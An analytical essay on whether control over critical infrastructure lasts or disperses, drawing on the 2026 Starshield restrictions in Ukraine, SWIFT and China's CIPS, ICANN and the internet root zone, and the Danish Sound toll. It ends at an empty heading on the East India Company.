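# Whether control over critical technological infrastructure lasts or dissipates

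## What it means to control infrastructure, and what would count as losing it

Some technical systems matter so much that whoever decides how they run has power over everyone who depends on them. Satellite internet became such a system for Ukraine after Russia's invasion. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Elon Musk that restrictions on his company SpaceX's Starlink network and its military version, Starshield, disrupted Ukrainian forces' communications from 13 to 24 October 2026. The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026) reports that Starshield stopped holding a connection above 160 km/h, a limit too low for some of the drones that intercept Russian drones, and that the army cancelled some operations.

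Scholars of international politics disagree about whether control over critical infrastructure lasts or fades. The disagreement is partly factual and partly about what "losing control" means. People say someone has lost control of a canal when it changes hands, when it gains competitors, or when it keeps working under new management.

### Critical infrastructure and chokepoints

Governments usually list critical infrastructure for their own territory, and the lists mostly agree on energy, transport, finance, communications and health. In *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, Kallenborn and Willis (2025) instead look at systems whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on numerous countries across multiple geographic regions". Some systems qualify because they work only as a worldwide whole. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions across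 borders. Others provide a service that would be hard to replace, like the seed vault on Svalbard, or carry a large share of wider traffic, like the Suez Canal.

How bad a failure is depends on its intensity, geographic reach and duration. Kallenborn and Willis point out that a total failure of satellite positioning for a fraction of a second might not matter, while permanently losing a quarter of the shipping capacity of the Suez or Panama Canal could do immense economic damage. A country that depends on such a system often has no legal authority over it, so it has to use diplomacy where it would use regulation at home.

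Their list is wide and includes the Amazonian forests and the World Trade Organization. A narrower definition is more useful for questions about control, in which critical infrastructure is a technical system whose loss would quickly do serious harm to the societies that depend on it. The speed matters because a country that loses access to a seed store probably has years to find another, while an army whose terminals drop out during an air raid has minutes.

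A chokepoint is a part of a system that users must pass through and cannot replace in the short run. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, warns against stretching the word to cover every weakness. A shortage of skilled workers may hold back an economy, but it is a chokepoint only if it sits in one particular place whose failure blocks a larger system. Whether users can find a replacement matters just as much. In an interview with the Japan Economic Foundation, a proponent of the idea that states weaponize economic networks said that if Australia refused to sell coal to China, China would pay more and buy elsewhere, but a global bank that lost access to dollar clearing, the system that settles payments in dollars, would stop being a global bank.

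Some infrastructure is easier to replace than other infrastructure, and how easy it is to replace can change over time. Ships that avoid the Red Sea can sail around southern Africa, which Wood says adds 10 to 15 days. Pipelines can carry only some of the Gulf's oil past the Strait of Hormuz. Russia at its peak supplied about 40 per cent of the European Union's imported natural gas, much of it through fixed pipelines. When it cut deliveries after invading Ukraine, Europe had to find other sources quickly and at great cost. The pipelines were a chokepoint at the time, but Russia's use of them gave Europe a strong reason to end its dependence on them quickly.

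### Four layers of control

Control is the practical ability to decide who may use a system, on what terms, and how it changes. The controller is the firm, state or coalition that holds this ability at a given time, and it need not be the owner. Control can be divided into four layers. Owning the assets brings the right to sell them and to collect what they earn. Operating them means running the system day to day, including repairs. Denying access means shutting out a particular user while everyone else continues to use the system. Setting the technical standard means choosing the formats and interfaces that equipment must follow to connect, which shapes what the system can later become.

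Coercion works mainly by denying access, and a state can have the power to do this without owning or running the infrastructure. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe coerced SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain the mechanism in *Weaponised interdependence*. Large networks tend to grow hubs, which are nodes with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can require the private firm there to hand over information or cut somebody off. Farrell and Newman call this denial of access the chokepoint effect.

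Starlink had already provided a simpler example before the October restrictions. Russian troops had been using its terminals in Ukraine despite American sanctions. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry set up a list of verified terminals, and terminals not on the list stopped working (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). An adviser to the Ukrainian minister claimed that Russian command had collapsed, while one Russian military blog said the radios still worked. Both had reasons to exaggerate. The arrangement is more revealing than either claim, because Ukraine helped decide which terminals were on the list in February but was asking others to restore its own service by October.

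Who decided to restrict Ukraine's access to Starshield was still in dispute in late November, when IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) appeared. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limit on speed was a matter for the military and ultimately the president, according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order had come from the White House, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Other unnamed sources, in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, attributed the decision to Musk. President Trump and his secretary of state denied any part in it. Knowing who owns Starshield does not settle whether the government made the decision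 and SpaceX carried it out, as Reuters' sources imply, or the company itself restricted the users of a system that, by Musk's account, belonged to the government, as CBS's sources imply.

A different party can hold each layer of control over the same infrastructure. Suppose that a single data cable links an island to the mainland. A pension fund owns the cable, and a foreign engineering company runs and repairs it under a thirty-year contract. The law of the mainland state lets a minister order any customer off the line, and an international association of engineers sets the signal format. The fund could sell the cable tomorrow without the islanders noticing. With a signed order, the minister could disconnect the island's banks that evening, despite neither owning the cable nor being able to repair it. The association cannot disconnect anyone this year, but by changing the format it can decide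 who has to buy new equipment five years from now, and from whom.

### Three things that look like losing control

Turnover means that control passes from one controller to another and stays as concentrated as before. Dispersion means that more independent actors share control than before. People often confuse both with a third outcome, the survival of the system under a new controller. Survival means only that the system itself, such as a canal or cable, lasts, regardless of how many actors control it.

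Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 was turnover, because shipowners still dealt with one canal and one authority in charge of it. Britain, France and Israel thought the loss serious enough to attack Egypt. Kallenborn and Willis cite research that identifies the stability of the Egyptian regime as the most important factor in whether the world gets the canal's economic benefit. They also mention a 1956 proposal for a users' association of fifteen countries. It would have been dispersion if such a body had come to share in decisions about who could pass and at what price.

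Remedies can also aim for turnover in who holds control. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in November 2026 that the committee could not authorise money for "government systems that the government will not fully control", IBTimes UK reported. If SpaceX did act alone in October, meeting his condition would move the power to deny access from a company to Washington. That might well be an improvement, but Ukraine would still depend on one foreign party.

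A user's risk of losing access depends on how control is shared as well as on how many actors share it. Suppose that three actors each refuse a given user in a given year with probability $p = 0.1$, independently of one another. If the user can get the service from any of the three, it loses access only when all of them refuse, with probability $p^3 = 0.001$. If it needs the consent of all three, because one owns the system, another runs it and a third licenses it, it loses access when any of them refuses, with probability $1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.271$. So a system that several actors control in this second way may leave its users more exposed than a system controlled by one. An alternative supplier protects users, but only if it doesn't refuse them together with the first supplier, and the United States and Europe did act together against the Iranian banks in 2012.

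Control over infrastructure can stay concentrated while the powers holding it change, so the fall of empires, which people who doubt that control can last often cite, shows only turnover. If four powers hold a strait in succession for fifty years each, all four fall, but a merchant faces exactly one toll collector on every day of those two centuries. Sometimes the number of controllers does rise, as when an empire breaks up into rival successors that each hold their own route. To find out whether it has risen, one has to count how many controllers a user could choose among before and after the fall.

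Whether turnover counts as a loss therefore depends on whose perspective we take. The old controller loses as much as it would through dispersion, but for everyone who depends on the system, little may change except who controls it.

### The dissipation thesis and the persistence thesis

In its strongest form, the dissipation thesis holds that concentrated control over critical infrastructure eventually disperses, and that using it aggressively speeds this up. Its supporters rely on four limits: law, economic competition, security rivals and competing systems. No single limit has to be reliable, because a controller must withstand all four for as long as it wants to keep its position, and failing to withstand any one puts that position at risk.

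The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye hold a version of this view, which Farrell and Newman describe in order to oppose. Keohane and Nye grant that the United States looks at first like the hub of the world's networks, but they see several possible hubs. They expect the asymmetries to shrink as parties who could once reach each other only through a go-between build their own links, filling "structural holes" in the network. Europe's search for other sources of gas is consistent with this. Kallenborn and Willis note that states may pull away from shared infrastructure merely because they fear somebody might one day use it against them.

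The persistence thesis holds that concentrated control tends to last, and that when a controller does fall, its position passes largely intact to a successor. The fall of an empire therefore doesn't by itself refute the thesis. Farrell and Newman make its central claim, that the shape of networks "generates enduring power imbalances among states". A defender can add that controllers can fight back by lobbying the legislature, buying a promising competitor or refusing to carry a rival's traffic, so a limit that works against a complacent controller may fail against one that resists. If control can re-form after it has dispersed, the dissipation thesis also loses much of its best argument, because a limit that breaks up control once may not keep it dispersed.

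Neither side specifies a number of years. "Enduring" could mean 20 years or 100, and so could the time it takes for structural holes to fill, so both sides can interpret the same period of history as support for their claim.

Evidence of dissipation would include users gaining a second, independent source of access and keeping it. The strongest evidence would be a controller trying to deny access and the target carrying on. Lower prices and milder terms also count if the controller granted them for fear of losing its users. Evidence of persistence would include a well-funded challenger that failed, a denial that still hurt after the controller had used it several times, or a new technology that ended up in as few hands as the old one. A sale, a change of flag or the announcement of a rival system shows little either way. The length of time control has lasted also matters, but its implications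 depend on whether the hazard rate, the chance that control ends in the next year given that it has lasted until now, rises or falls with age.

By these tests, the Starshield affair slightly favours persistence. KJZZ reported that Ukraine's defence minister credited the return of service in October to "direct dialogue" by President Zelenskyy, not to any substitute. On 12 November, according to the letter from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee members, Ukraine reported new disruptions along the whole front. But a few weeks is a poor test of either thesis, because building a second satellite network takes much longer.

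The long-term question differs from the ordinary one because a century of control is long in politics but short compared with the future of civilisation. If control tends to disperse slowly, that would not help the people who lose access in the meantime, but it could still determine the eventual outcome unless a lock-in came first. A lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

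## Why networks keep their controllers: payment messaging and internet addresses

Anyone who holds the persistence thesis has to explain why users stay with a controller they distrust. In payment and communication systems, the usual explanation is that each user stays because the others do. This is a network effect, in which a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Leaving is harder still because of switching costs, which are what a user must spend or give up to move to another system.

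### Why a better rival can fail

Suppose 100 people each use one of two payment networks, and each values a network at its quality plus one unit for every person on it, including themselves. The incumbent has 90 users and quality $q$. The entrant has 10 users and quality $q + d$, where $d$ is its quality advantage. A user of the incumbent gets $q + 90$. If she moves alone, the entrant will have 11 users and she will get $q + d + 11$, so she gains only if $d > 79$.

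Now suppose all 90 move together. Each goes from $q + 90$ to $q + d + 100$, and the ten already on the entrant gain 90 each. Part of this gain comes from having everybody in one place. Gathering on the incumbent would achieve that too, but it would give each user only $q + 100$, so everyone does best by gathering on the entrant if it is even slightly better. They may still all stay where they are, because whoever moved first would be worse off.

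Leaving is therefore easier when more users can move at once. If $k$ of the incumbent's users move as a group, each gains when $d > 80 - k$. A group of 40 would need an entrant more than 40 units better, while a group of 80 would move to any better entrant. This is why a government that can direct many banks at once is a more serious challenger than a start-up with a better product.

If moving also costs each user $s$ in new software, retraining and new contracts, the lone user needs $d > 79 + s$ and the group needs $d > 80 - k + s$. Coordination overcomes the network effect, but each member of the group still pays $s$.

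In practice, a bank can often join a second network and keep the first, which the example assumes is impossible. The bank has to pay a cost to join, but it keeps all its existing connections. A rival can therefore sign up many members and still carry little traffic, though those members can use it if the incumbent refuses to serve them.

### Arthur's model and the keyboard dispute

None of this explains how the incumbent got its 90 users. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an account in which chance plays a large part. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

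Suppose that A's natural supporters value it 5 units above B, that B's supporters have the opposite preference, and that each earlier adopter adds one unit to a technology's value. Each newcomer is equally likely to be either kind of supporter. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival. Once A leads by 6, its larger following outweighs the taste of B's supporters, and every later newcomer chooses A. The same happens in reverse if B gets 6 ahead. One side reaches that lead after 36 arrivals on average, and which side it is depends entirely on the order in which people arrive.

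The better technology is still more likely to win. If B's supporters prefer it by 15 units instead of 5, B is the better choice for the group as a whole. A now needs a lead of 16 to win over B's supporters, while B still needs a lead of only 6 to win over A's. B wins about 73 per cent of the time, but A wins the other 27 per cent despite being the worse technology.

Arthur uses "lock-in" to mean only that a market has become stuck with one technology, not that the long-run future has narrowed. He concludes that the result may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change it. In the example, if A leads by $n$, one of its own supporters will choose B only for a subsidy of more than $n + 5$ units, so a subsidy that would have decided the contest at the tenth arrival is too small by the thousandth. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, the economist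 Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start. Arthur's contribution was to treat the start as a series of random events.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that early accidents had left typists with an inferior layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Part of the evidence for a better layout was a 1944 US Navy study in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard improved their speed by as much as 75 per cent. But a 1956 government study found QWERTY at least as efficient, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and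 found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies it cites put Dvorak only about 2 to 6 per cent ahead.

Their evidence badly weakens the claim that the market chose the wrong keyboard. It does much less to weaken the claim that users stay with whatever they have. Typists may be right to stay with QWERTY, since an advantage of a few per cent may not cover the cost of retraining. If Dvorak had been 75 per cent faster, a large employer could have retrained its own staff and profited without waiting for anyone else to switch. An established standard therefore keeps out a slightly better rival but might not keep out a far better one.

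QWERTY also has no controller. No firm or government can cut a typist off from it, however many people use it. A network effect preserves control as well as a standard only if somebody can set terms at a point users cannot avoid.

### How states come to control hubs

Farrell and Newman explain how such points arise without anyone planning them. New members of a network are slightly more likely to connect to members that already have many connections. Users go where other users are, providers save money by routing traffic through a centre, and firms at the centre learn things that make them even more attractive to connect to. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A challenger then has to offer something better and persuade many users to leave together, which is the problem the 90 users faced.

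Besides the chokepoint effect, Farrell and Newman describe a panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. A state with access to a hub's records learns what its rivals are doing, even if they never deal with that state directly. British military planners had this advantage before the First World War. London was then the centre of the world's trade, finance and insurance, so the planners could see how strategic goods moved.

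A government with jurisdiction over a hub also needs suitable domestic institutions to spy through it or cut others off from it, as Farrell and Newman illustrate by comparing finance with the internet. In finance, the US Treasury had powers to demand data and enforce sanctions. American firms were just as dominant on the internet, and the law let the government collect their data on foreigners, but it had no similar means of making them cut off another country. The government had also committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of its control. As the theory predicts, the United States spied extensively through the internet's hubs and rarely used them to exclude anyone.

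Farrell and Newman call this a "plausibility probe", and two cases picked by the theory's own proponents cannot be a severe test. Still, the comparison is evidence against the simpler theory that power depends only on the size of a country's market, because the same country behaved differently in the two networks. They also limit their claim. The oil market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control, and even where hubs exist, they expect states to stay only while the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks.

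### SWIFT

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a single controller. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system for sending payment instructions and hoped to sell it to others. European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about relying on it, so a group of them set up SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, and its success was uncertain for much of that decade. The banks could choose their network because they acted together before any electronic system had a large lead.

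By 2016, according to Farrell and Newman, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through SWIFT. European competition law had helped it grow. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions joined as a result and came to depend on it.

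Governments first took an interest in SWIFT because of its data. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and held out until the US Treasury issued subpoenas after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The subpoenas were particularly hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. Some European politicians later objected on civil liberties grounds, but the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as the Americans shared what they found.

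The next step was to deny access to the network. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. In January 2012 an American pressure group accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The next month a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT, and in March the EU prohibited it from serving the listed Iranian banks. The exclusion hurt Iran enough that its foreign minister made lifting it a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the resulting agreement lifted it.

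When the United States left that agreement in 2018, the EU opposed a second exclusion. SWIFT removed major Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if Europe had been united against it. The events of 2018 suggest that an American threat could be enough despite EU opposition. The banks still owned SWIFT and its staff in Belgium still ran it, but in this case the United States had most of the practical power to decide who could use it.

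After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU disconnected designated Russian banks from SWIFT, as Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) recounts. Vladimir Putin had responded to talk of financial sanctions in 2014 by warning that they would drive countries towards other payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

### Does using the chokepoint wear it out?

Putin had an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic of network effects gives the warning some support. A user whom the incumbent has expelled no longer gets 90 units there, so almost any alternative will do. Suppose the incumbent in the earlier example expels ten of its 90 users and they join the entrant. The split is now 80 to 20, and a lone user will move if the entrant is more than 59 units better, down from 79. Each expelled user who joins the entrant thus lowers the barrier for everyone else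 by two units. How much this matters depends on how large the expelled users are and whether others leave out of fear.

The most important alternative is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which the country's central bank launched on 8 October 2015 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025). CIPS settles payments, and only in yuan, whereas SWIFT carries messages about payments in any currency. Although people often call CIPS China's version of SWIFT, it is closer to the American Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS), which banks use to clear large dollar payments.

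CIPS grew from 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at launch, according to China Daily, to 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants by the end of August 2026, according to newmoney's *Κίνα*. Indirect participants are banks that connect through a direct participant. The value of CIPS payments rose by 43 per cent in 2024, to 175.49 trillion yuan, FXC Intelligence (2025) reports. Growth slowed to 3 per cent in 2025, then picked up again in 2026. Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*, which relays Bloomberg's calculations, puts the total for the first ten months of 2026 at 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion. That is more than in all of 2025, and at the same pace the full-year total would be roughly a fifth higher than 2025's.

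But CIPS is still small beside the dollar system. It handled $26 trillion in 2025, against $526 trillion for CHIPS, according to The Business Times' *Is China prepared to give up control?*. It also handles relatively few payments, most of them presumably large. FXC Intelligence counted 8.2 million transactions in 2024, averaging about 21 million yuan each. SWIFT carried nearly 800 times as many messages in 2016. That ratio overstates the difference, because a payment can require several messages and some messages don't concern payments, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

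Currency shares are harder to interpret, because a payment that leaves SWIFT also leaves its statistics. In August 2026 the dollar accounted for 52.09 per cent of the value of payments on SWIFT, the euro for 21.37 per cent and the yuan for 3.26 per cent, Voronoi reports. The dollar's share had reached 50.5 per cent in December 2025, then the highest since SWIFT changed how it collects the data in 2023, according to 聯合新聞網's *美元全球支付占比50.5%創新高 人民幣降至2.7%*. The yuan's share peaked at 4.7 per cent in July 2024. The Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, thinks that more and more yuan payments are leaving SWIFT, as 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) reports.

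*Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the statistics miss. It reports an estimate by Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, that the yuan accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of international payments once CIPS and banks' internal transfers are counted too. If his measure adds only yuan payments to SWIFT's total, the yuan payments outside SWIFT are worth about 3 to 4 per cent of what SWIFT still carries. Including them would lower the dollar's share from 52 to about 50 per cent. Pan has reason to prefer a high estimate, and some of the internal transfers may never have been on SWIFT. So more than a decade after the first Iranian exclusion, the amount that has moved off SWIFT appears small.

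Not all of that movement is a response to sanctions either. Goldman Sachs, whose report 凤凰网 summarises, found that the yuan's share in settling China's goods trade rose from 13 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent, but also that bond investment now makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions. Foreigners who buy Chinese bonds need yuan whether or not they fear sanctions. The Business Times does link the jump in yuan trade to Russia's and Iran's dependence on China. Their case is the best evidence for the claim that control wears out, because the controller shut them out and they went on trading. But to a considerable extent they exchanged dependence on the dollar system for dependence on China, and did not gain a choice among several suppliers.

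China's own policies discourage others from using its payment system. The Business Times notes that China limits the movement of capital in and out of the country, and that foreign investors worry about getting their money out. A banker in The Straits Times' *China’s plan to make renminbi a global currency enters faster phase* says that institutions will not hold large balances in renminbi without better ways to manage the risk. A payment system that runs on renminbi is of limited use to a bank that doesn't want the currency. China could relax these limits to gain influence over the financial system abroad, but it would have to give up some control over its own.

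Standard Chartered's chief economist for China told Bloomberg that steady growth in the number of CIPS participants probably matters more than the annual value of CIPS payments, because payments could then shift to CIPS easily when needed. If she is right, SWIFT could keep nearly all its traffic while the threat of exclusion from it weakened. A bank that has joined CIPS has already done part of the work of switching, but CIPS would not help it with payments in dollars or euros, which together make up nearly three-quarters of the value on SWIFT.

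The record so far supports a limited version of the claim. Countries that lose access build or join alternatives, and a few others prepare backups in case they lose it too, but most users have stayed. Farrell and Newman thought the main danger to the United States would come from its allies, which could set up their own hubs and which rely on the existing ones far more than China or Russia does. Germany's foreign minister was already calling for separate European payment channels in 2018. If European banks moved as a group, that would be much closer to the case of 80 users leaving together than anything Iran or Russia could do.

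Rivals can also respond without leaving the network, by finding a chokepoint of their own. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States must now defend itself against other powers that can use such chokepoints. Edward Fishman, also in Foreign Affairs, gives the example of rare earths, metals of which China refines roughly 90 per cent. He contrasts this with American tariffs. The United States takes only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, so a country shut out entirely could still sell to nearly 90 per cent of the world economy.

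Retaliation of this kind may make a controller more reluctant to use its power, but it doesn't disperse control over either system. A manufacturer that needs both dollars and rare earths is safer only if each government holds back for fear of the other.

### The internet's root zone

Payment systems need staff, settlement accounts and money. The top of the internet's naming system is little more than a list, so it shows more clearly what a network effect can do by itself. When someone types a web address, their computer has to find out which machine the name refers to. The root zone is the master list that tells computers where to look up names ending in .com, .fr and so on. Anyone can publish a rival list at almost no cost. But if two lists gave different answers for the same ending, the same address could lead to different websites on computers using different lists. A government could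 order every internet provider in its territory to switch to a new list, but it couldn't order the foreigners its citizens want to reach to do the same.

The US government deliberately kept this list out of other governments' control. In the 1990s Jon Postel, an early technical leader of the internet, planned a global body to regulate it, with help from the UN's telecommunications agency. Farrell and Newman report that the US government stopped him by threatening criminal sanctions. It gave authority over domain names to a new private non-profit corporation under Californian law, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN's authority rested on a contract with the Department of Commerce, which gave the US government an implicit veto. The veto was mainly a safeguard against other states taking over ICANN, and Farrell and Newman do not regard it as a tool for everyday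 interference.

Other governments disliked the arrangement. In 2005 it looked as if the EU might join non-democratic countries in trying to move domain names to a conventional international organisation, and the United States pushed back hard. Pressure returned in 2012. The following year Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much the United States was spying through the internet's hubs, which made its special position harder to defend. The United States accepted that ICANN should be separate from the government, and its oversight ended in autumn 2016. Some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, said the United States was giving away the internet.

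In 2016 the US government gave up only its power to block changes to the list, which nobody had owned in the way that a company owns a cable. Decisions that had needed approval from both ICANN and Washington now needed only ICANN's. ICANN continued to coordinate the naming system, and engineers' standards bodies continued to set the technical formats. The result is closer to a turnover of control than to a dispersion of it. Companies, engineers and governments all take part in ICANN's deliberations, which could be called a form of shared control, but they took part before 2016 too, and users who dislike a decision have no second root to turn to.

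The episode gives some unexpected support to the claim that control wears out. American surveillance through cables and technology firms helped end the government's formal role in a different part of the internet. The network effect kept everyone on one list, but it did not protect the Commerce Department's contract, which the government could give up without any user having to switch to a rival root.

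The United States still has some of what Farrell and Newman think a state needs to use a hub. ICANN remains a Californian corporation, so American courts and lawmakers have jurisdiction over it. But Washington lacks a legal instrument for ordering ICANN to remove another country from the list. Farrell and Newman point out that domestic institutions can change when a government perceives a new threat, as American surveillance law did after 2001.

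## Control of passages: the Danish Sound, the East India companies and rocket launch

Unlike users of a network, who stay because other users do, users of a passage stay because they have no other way through. A merchant ship bound for the Baltic once had to sail through one of three Danish straits, no matter how few other ships did, and a satellite today has to be launched on somebody's rocket.

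### How a passage pays for its own defence

Suppose 1,000 merchants use a strait each year, and the next best route would cost each of them 300 coins more. Whoever controls the strait can charge each merchant almost 300 coins before they switch routes, which brings in almost 300,000 a year. If the controller spent 50,000 a year on a fort that raised the extra cost of the other route to 500, it could charge almost 500 and would be about 150,000 a year better off after paying for the fort. The controller therefore has both the money and a good reason to make the alternatives worse.

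The merchants might fight instead. None of them would pay for a war to save 500 coins a year, but together they pay 500,000 a year, so if their governments split the cost of a 2-million-coin war, the savings would cover it in four years. The controller can reduce this danger by charging less than the alternatives would allow. It can also exempt the strongest users, so that the rest would have to fight without them.

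A government that controls a passage comes to rely on the revenue. If a company controls the passage, the government may come to rely on the company's loans, ships or rockets, and then hesitate to restrain the company for fear of losing them or helping a foreign rival.

### The Danish Sound

The Sound is the strait between what are now Denmark and Sweden. King Eric of Pomerania, who ruled both shores, began charging ships to pass through it in the 1420s. Historians usually give the year as 1429, but *Guldet fra Øresund*, a Danish book on the toll, says he may have started a year or two earlier. According to *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857* (Gøbel, 2010), the basic charge per passage was one rose noble, an English coin containing 7.8 grams of gold. Several towns of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, were exempt, and some Dutch towns later became exempt too.

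Every ship had to stop at Elsinore, where Eric had built a castle. Toll revenue later paid for its replacement, Kronborg. Guns on both shores could fire on any ship that refused to stop. According to History Today's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues*, captains who took another strait still owed the dues, and a second royal castle at Nyborg controlled the Great Belt, the main alternative.

In 1548 the crown added a charge of 1 per cent of the cargo's value, which gave captains a reason to declare less than the cargo was worth. At least one king responded by claiming the right to buy any cargo at its declared value. A captain who understated his cargo's value by 1,000 coins saved 10 in toll but lost 1,000 if the king bought it. On average, cheating paid only if the king bought fewer than one in a hundred of the undervalued cargoes. The king needed few inspectors, but he needed enough force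 to make captains sell.

Christian IV raised the toll much further. In 1638 he increased the charge on ships by a third and quadrupled the charge on many goods, and the toll on saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, reached 80 per cent. Gøbel reports that annual revenue rose from 233,000 rigsdaler, the Danish silver currency, in 1635 to 499,000 in 1641. The Dutch, the leading shipping nation, protested. In 1643 Sweden attacked, and Hvidegaard notes that historians often give the toll a central part in the outbreak of that war. Denmark lost, and in 1645 it had to cut its rates sharply, stop searching Dutch ships and exempt Swedish ones altogether. Revenue over the next few years averaged 125,000 rigsdaler, a quarter of the 1641 figure.

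In 1658, after another defeat, Denmark gave Sweden the eastern shore but continued to collect the toll for 199 years. Even specialists have found this odd. Leon Jespersen's chapter on the subject is called *God alone knows why they still paid up* (2017).

The toll survived partly because Denmark still held Elsinore and both of the other straits. Sweden now had guns opposite Kronborg, but it did not pay the toll until 1720 and so had little reason to challenge it. When Sweden renewed the war later in 1658, a Dutch fleet defeated the Swedish fleet in the Sound on 8 November, as Royal Collection Trust's *A view of Oresund, 1658* records. The Dutch had complained about the toll more than anyone, but they probably preferred Danish control because they had just won good terms from a weakened Denmark and could expect worse from a Sweden that held both shores.

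Treaties also helped sustain the toll. Gøbel points out that seafaring nations had gradually come to recognise the king's right to it. From the 1640s Denmark published its rates for English and Dutch cargoes, and the same principles later covered other countries and lasted until 1842. A country that refused to pay would have put these agreed limits at risk. By then the toll depended less on guns than on the payers' acceptance. Its share of Danish state revenue grew from about 4.5 per cent in the late seventeenth century to 8 per cent in the 1780s and around 10 per cent for long periods of the nineteenth century.

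### How the toll ended

By the nineteenth century, stopping at Elsinore often delayed a ship by a day or two. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's proceedings, the MP Bramley-Moore told the House of Commons in March 1857 that shipowners had complained mainly about the delay and less about the expense. The Chancellor of the Exchequer thought both were harmful. The delay mattered for the bargain that followed because it cost shipowners money that Denmark never received, so ending it would make the payers better off by more than Denmark lost.

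The United States had been complaining about the toll since the 1830s. Under the *General Convention of Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation*, which it had signed with Denmark in 1826, American ships paid no more than those of the most favoured nation. Either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, and it lapsed on 15 April 1856. According to *The Sound Toll at Elsinore*, a standard history, the threat of an American attack hastened the toll's end. Denmark could not easily settle the dispute by exempting American ships, because other countries could have claimed the same exemption under the most-favoured-nation clauses that had made the toll orderly.

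Prussia and Britain supported the Americans, and Denmark decided to sell its right to the toll. The seafaring states agreed at a conference in Copenhagen in 1856 to pay Denmark 33.5 million rigsdaler, and the toll ended on 1 April 1857. Britain's share was £1,125,206, about a third of the total. UK Parliament's *Treaty for the Redemption of the Sound Dues* lists Sweden, which owned the opposite shore, among the countries that were to pay. The United States signed a separate agreement ten days after the toll ended. Brazil never paid its share, and Denmark forgave the debt in 2007.

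The toll was bringing in about 2.5 million rigsdaler a year, so Denmark received a little over 13 years' income, which gives a rough idea of how secure the toll was. At an interest rate $r$, an income of $y$ a year with a constant hazard rate $h$ is worth about $y/(r+h)$ today. With $y = 2.5$ million and a price of 33.5 million, $r + h$ is about 7.5 per cent. If the interest rate was 4 per cent, the price fits a government that expected a 3.5 per cent chance each year of losing the toll without compensation. This figure is only indicative, because the price came out of diplomatic bargaining and the calculation ignores any growth in trade. But Denmark would have held out for more if it had thought the toll was safe, and would have taken much less if it had expected to lose it within a few years.

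The straits became free to all commercial shipping. Denmark's right to charge a toll disappeared and nobody took it over, so this was neither turnover nor dispersion. It is one of the clearest historical cases for the dissipation thesis, though it came more than four centuries after Eric's first toll. It also depended on the users acting together. Denmark had withstood protests from individual countries for centuries, partly by giving the strongest of them better terms, and it gave up the toll only when one country had left the system and most of the others wanted it to end.

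### The English East India Company

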